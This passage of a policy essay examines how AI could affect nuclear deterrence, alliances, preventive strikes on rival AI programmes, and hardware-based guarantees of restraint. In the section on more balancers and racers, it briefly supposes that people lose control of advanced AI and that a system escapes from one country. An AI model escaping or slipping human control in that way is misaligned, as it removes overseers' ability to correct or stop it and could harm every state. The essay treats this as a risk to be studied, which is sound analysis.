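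AI could also prevent false alarms. It doesn't get tired, and it may recognise a harmless rocket launch faster than a person would. That could give leaders a few more minutes to question a warning. But if officers distrust a good system, they may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

Horowitz thinks the danger will change over time. At first, people expect too much of a new technology and trust it when they shouldn't. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves, much as Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt better rifles. Eventually experience brings their expectations closer to what the technology can do. This pattern is plausible, but AI is changing so quickly that officers may have to repeat it with each new system.

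The Pentagon seems to be moving slowly for now on putting AI into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp, revisiting an argument they made in 2024, say this work is "clearly taking a back seat" to the use of AI in planning, intelligence and office work. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp see as modest progress, though they think much work remains.

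Even if a state promises human control, its president may make the final decision after an AI system has identified the attack, judged the enemy's intentions and drawn up the list of responses. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that it is unclear what would count as meaningful human control in such a case. It recommends that every nuclear state carry out independent safety reviews of AI throughout its nuclear forces, including in the intelligence that leaders see. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

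### Is doubt enough to weaken deterrence?

Leaders who fear that AI could disarm them may be quicker to fire, even if the fear is unfounded.

Suppose a government receives a warning of an attack and has to decide whether to launch at once. It considers starting a nuclear war over a false alarm twice as bad as losing its ability to retaliate. If it thinks that waiting carries only a 5 percent risk of losing that ability in a real attack, it should launch only if it is at least 98 percent sure that the warning is genuine. If reports about a rival's AI convince it that the risk is 90 percent, it needs to be only 69 percent sure.

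The victim's doubts don't by themselves make a deliberate attack more attractive. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, and an attacker that knows its AI doesn't work should still expect retaliation. A nervous victim that might fire early could be even more frightening to attack. The danger is greater if the attacker also overestimates its own AI, which Horowitz thinks is most likely while the technology is new. Both sides would then believe the attacker could win, so the attacker might take risks while the victim prepares to fire.

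Horowitz expects states to be more careful about using AI in their nuclear forces if they trust their ability to retaliate. They don't need an automated response, so they have little reason to accept its risks. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to automate, since they have more reason to fear a disarming strike. Dictators might also like a system that relies on fewer soldiers who could disobey them, although they would have to trust the machine instead.

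Agreements to keep humans in control face the same difficulty, because the governments most likely to automate retaliation are the least likely to join them. A state with submarines safely at sea can give up automatic retaliation at little risk, but a state that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in the first half hour may see automation as its best protection.

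## If AI weakened deterrence, would the number of powers matter again?

Whether the number of powers would matter again depends on how AI affects the ability to retaliate. If every nuclear power keeps that ability, another great power adds little to the others' safety, because each can already deter an attack alone. The new power creates more pairs of rivals that might go to war by mistake, though it may also protect a state that has no nuclear weapons. But AI could give one state the ability to disarm the rest, or give several states the ability to disarm one another. It could also leave retaliation intact and give one state dominance by other means.

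### One attacker, several victims

Delaney thinks even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear rival completely. Swarms of tiny drones might jam missile launchers with small explosions, but he expects that dozens of weapons could survive. Suppose, though, that an attacker had a 60 percent chance of disarming any one of three states, and all three would retaliate if it attacked any of them. It would then have to disarm all three to escape retaliation. If its chances against each were independent, it would succeed with probability 0.6³, or about 22 percent.

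Allies' nuclear forces add up in this example, contrary to Waltz's view, even without a shared command, because each force is another chance for the attacker to fail. That gives threatened powers a good reason to look for allies again, as Burns expected they would if disarming strikes became easier.

The drop from 60 to 22 percent exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because a 40 percent risk of retaliation from a single state would already deter almost anyone. Pooling matters most when the attacker is nearly certain of success. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of success against each state, facing three allied states instead of one raises its risk of retaliation from 1 percent to 3 percent, and facing ten raises it to about 10 percent. An attacker willing to run a 2 percent risk would attack one such state but not three.

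As with a fleet of submarines, the calculation fails if the same invention exposes everyone. Suppose a new sensor has a 50 percent chance of working, and the attacker's chance of disarming each state is 95 percent if it works and 25 percent if it doesn't. The attacker's average chance of disarming any one state is still 60 percent, but allies now help much less, and they don't help at all if success depends entirely on the sensor.

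| States that would retaliate | Chance of disarming all, if independent | If a shared sensor matters a lot | If everything depends on the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 30% | 60% |

Allies can make their forces less likely to be exposed together by relying on different weapons. A sensor that finds submarines would expose three allies' submarine fleets at once, but it would not find another ally's missile trucks. Three forces with different weapons may therefore deter better than ten similar ones.

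The attacker could also strike only one state and bet that the others will stay out. It would have a 60 percent chance of disarming its victim, and the two untouched allies would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear exchange that could destroy them. If each has a probability *w* of retaliating, independently of the other, the attacker escapes with probability

0.6 × (1 − *w*)².

If *w* is 10 percent, the attacker has a 49 percent chance of escaping, so pooling achieves little. Attacking all three becomes the better plan only if *w* is above 40 percent. An ally's promise therefore has to be fairly believable, though not certain. The allies have some reason to keep it, since a state that stays out may be the next victim and will have one fewer partner.

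### What could allies share besides a promise?

In July 2025, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces but would keep them independent, much as Waltz would have expected. Allies can share other things without giving up the decision to fire.

Warning data is probably the easiest thing for allies to share. If each of three allies independently has a 50 percent chance of noticing that a rival is preparing a disarming strike, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will notice. A few days' warning is enough to send submarines to sea and move launchers out of their garrisons. Even an ally without nuclear weapons can contribute radar stations or underwater microphones. It can also offer ports and airfields, which give the attacker more places to search and hit.

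Sharing AI is harder because a government that hands over its best model may lose control of it. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible solution. Each AI chip would have a security processor inside a sealed enclosure. The processor could check what the chip was doing and block forbidden uses. One state could then give another a model to run privately, and the recipient could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The arrangement could also prevent the first state from taking the model back. An ally could use the model to look for weaknesses in its own command system or to design better decoys.

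Shared sensors and AI make each ally harder to disarm, which is most useful to states that don't entirely trust their allies' promises. Deterrence still requires the willingness to retaliate.

### What if several states could disarm one another?

A state that learned to disarm its rivals might not be the only one for long. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that no technological advantage lasts very long, because competitors copy it or find something better. He points to AI's growing ability to track submarines, missiles and other targets that survive by moving. If several powers acquired this ability before anyone found a defence, each could destroy the others' forces by firing first.

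With two such powers, a successful first strike removes the only danger. With five, a state has to disarm four rivals at once to be safe. If it has a 90 percent chance against each, it has only a 66 percent chance against all four. If it attacks just one, it uses up many of its weapons and still faces three armed powers that have seen what it is willing to do. A first strike is therefore less rewarding when there are more powers.

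But having more rivals also makes waiting more dangerous. If each rival has a 5 percent chance of striking during a crisis, a state with one rival runs a 5 percent risk by waiting, and a state with four runs a 19 percent risk. In the old balance of power, other states had months to form a coalition against an aggressor. A nuclear war could be over in half an hour, and bystanders might fire too, fearing that they were next. More powers would probably do harm, at least until they found new ways to protect their forces.

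### Dominance without a disarming strike

A country that led in AI might have the largest economy, the best drones and access to everyone else's computer networks, even if it could never stop nuclear retaliation. If it made demands of other countries, they would probably not start a nuclear war over them, as with Fearon's disputed island and Snyder's border district. Extra powers help most in this situation, because countries can combine their armies, money and markets but may not be able to combine promises to retaliate in the same way.

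In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think losing an AI race would be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage, because the other nations, at least jointly, could avoid domination and might eventually catch up.

A coalition of middle powers that tried to balance the United States by building equally large data centres would need a great deal of money. Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to a House committee on competition with China, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Matching the four American companies would take about 37 companies spending at Alibaba's rate.

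A weaker state might do better by withholding something the leader needs. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes many of the chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If the leader has no substitute, one supplier may have more influence over it than ten ordinary allies. But the leader's AI might help it develop a substitute, so suppliers would have to use their influence early.

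### Can balancing keep up with an AI lead?

Pooling resources gives states a one-time gain, but an AI lead could keep growing. Suppose the leader has twice the AI capability of each of four other powers. If those four pool their capabilities perfectly, their coalition starts with twice as much as the leader. If the leader's advantage over each of them doubles every year, the leader catches up with the coalition after one year. A coalition of eight would stay ahead for two years. Each doubling of the membership therefore adds only as much time as the leader needs to double its advantage. If that takes three months, expanding the coalition from four powers to eight adds three months.

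Diplomats can form alliances quickly when they are frightened enough, as those of Britain, Austria and France did in secret during the Congress of Vienna. But after signing a treaty, the coalition's members would still have to build data centres and agree on who pays for them and who controls the results.

However, a lead in AI takes time to become a lead in power. Mazarr expects many of the benefits to take years, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make the products. He also thinks that some fields, including biology and strategic decisions, are too complicated for much greater intelligence to produce equally large gains. If he is right, a coalition has time to respond to the advances it sees. But if AI mainly improves software, such as cyberweapons or programs that analyze existing satellite images, the coalition may have very little time.

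A threatened state could also build its own nuclear weapons. Bracken thinks nuclear weapons are more deeply embedded in international politics now than during the Cold War, including among second- and third-rank countries. Interest in having them has grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. In March 2025, as doubts about American protection increased, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should consider options involving nuclear weapons.

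A national arsenal would protect a state's survival against an AI leader that could not disarm it. If the leader could disarm nuclear states, new ones might be the easiest targets. If a new nuclear state took as long as China did to build a secure force, the AI lead it was worried about could easily become decisive before the force was ready.

### Would states attack before it was too late?

A state that expects to lose the AI race may attack its rival's programme while it still can. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has the technology knows what it can do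 and may have better weapons, whereas a state without it would have to attack a stronger opponent over something that might not work.

Jack Clark (2025) summarises a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. By his account, the decision whether to attack depends on how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

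A simple formula can combine them. Let *L* be what a state would lose if its rival came to dominate it, and *q* the chance that this happens if the state does nothing. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war. For a state that weighs only expected losses, an attack pays if

*sqL* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of working. It also has a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would add a loss of 100, so *C* is 30. Attacking is worthwhile only if the state thinks it has more than a 60 percent chance of being dominated if it doesn't attack.

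Beliefs about AI can therefore matter as much as AI itself. The study found the risk greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar pattern in RAND exercises about how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

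The number of AI powers also affects the calculation. If a state sees an 80 percent chance of domination by a single rival, attacking that rival is worth 40, which is more than the 30 it would lose by fighting. If the same danger is spread evenly over four rivals, attacking any one of them is worth only 10, and the other three would also benefit from the war. Having several AI powers at roughly the same level should make preventive attack less attractive, but each additional power is another government that might overestimate the danger and attack.

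Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they think either country might run that risk if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself at great speed. The United States ran a similar risk over Cuba in 1962. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

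Some American analysts want the government to plan for such an attack. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) that Stokes wants Washington to plan how and when it would intervene to stop China from getting AGI first. At an event in September 2026, he discussed options up to military strikes on Chinese data centres, which he acknowledged could lead to full-scale war.

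Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and include the American homeland in its retaliation. He presented this as a way to deter the attack, which in the formula means raising *C*. Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for bombing. He thinks building AGI first would not automatically let either country dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into economic, military and political power. That makes *q* lower than many supporters of an AI race assume.

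### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

A leader that wants to avoid a preventive attack can try to lower *q* by convincing its rivals that it won't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this.

The main difficulty is that the promise has to hold after the leader has become far more powerful. If dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, it will break any promise when the penalty for doing so is less than 100. A damaged reputation may be a much smaller penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dominant United States would have less reason to care what other countries thought. A new president may also want different things, and even the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible.

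Spending money to show good faith does not solve this. Suppose the United States pays 20 up front as a sign of restraint. Its rivals would learn nothing from the payment, because an aggressive US government would pay it too. That government would avoid a war now and still be 80 better off after dominating everyone later.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The United States could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It is hard to find a large enough penalty, though. Chips that seem very valuable today might be worth little to a country with superintelligence, which might also be able to take them back by force.

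Their more speculative ideas would make aggression technically difficult, for example by having missiles disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. Rivals would have to verify that the restriction worked and that the United States had no secret stock of unrestricted missiles. The United States would worry that an enemy could trick its weapons into switching off.

Patell and Guest admit that these measures would probably not satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and misuse it. But real governments are unlikely to be certain. In the earlier example, reducing *q* from 70 to 55 percent is enough that an attack is no longer worthwhile. Modest steps might achieve that reduction. For example, Congress could take more control over decisions to use force, and developers could train American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

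Reassurance gets harder as the number of rivals grows, because one unconvinced government is enough to start a war. If the United States has five rivals and a 90 percent chance of reassuring each, and these chances are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of reassuring all five.

Aarne and Petrie's chips could support two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, through limits on computing power, shared access to the best models, or a veto that let each bloc shut down much of the others' AI hardware. The veto resembles MAIM but would not involve bombing. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep its lead as long as it did not develop anything that undermined its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

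The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, under which it could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. Its rivals have good reason to refuse. Nobody knows which future invention might make a disarming strike possible, so inspectors might have to watch a country's entire research system. If a dangerous invention appeared, the rivals would by then be too far behind to bargain effectively. They should push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while the leader still has something to fear from them.

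Such a guarantee would also have gaps. Better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing power, just as they would weaken MAIM's red lines, and a state with more chips could find those algorithms faster. The hardware also has to be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for a chip that would work only if the processors agreed. This is easiest with two blocs. With nine suspicious powers, the hardware would be more complicated, and under any rule that required unanimous approval, each power would have a veto.

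### More balancers, but also more racers

A power that builds its own advanced AI can help restrain the leader, but it can also cause an accident. Rendall and colleagues argue that in the AI race, unlike in earlier arms races, people could lose control of the technology altogether. Being well armed would not protect other states from this, since a system that escaped from one country could harm them all.

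Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance a year of causing such a disaster. The total risk is about 4 percent a year with two developers and nearly 10 percent with five. If the tougher competition also leads each of the five to take fewer precautions, raising its risk to 3 percent, the total reaches 14 percent. Adding AI powers could therefore make the world more dangerous even if it prevented any of them from dominating the rest.

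This shared danger could also give rivals a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race. When the analysis includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to more actors, the players cooperate under some conditions to limit that spread. A would-be balancer would then have to give up building its own advanced AI, which it is unlikely to do unless it can get the benefits another way.

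States could share models, so that more of them could use advanced AI than develop it. Ten allies could protect their forces with one carefully tested system, with one developer's risk of an accident instead of ten. But they would also share the system's faults, so an attacker that found a way to fool it could fool all ten at once. Their chances of surviving a disarming strike would no longer be independent.
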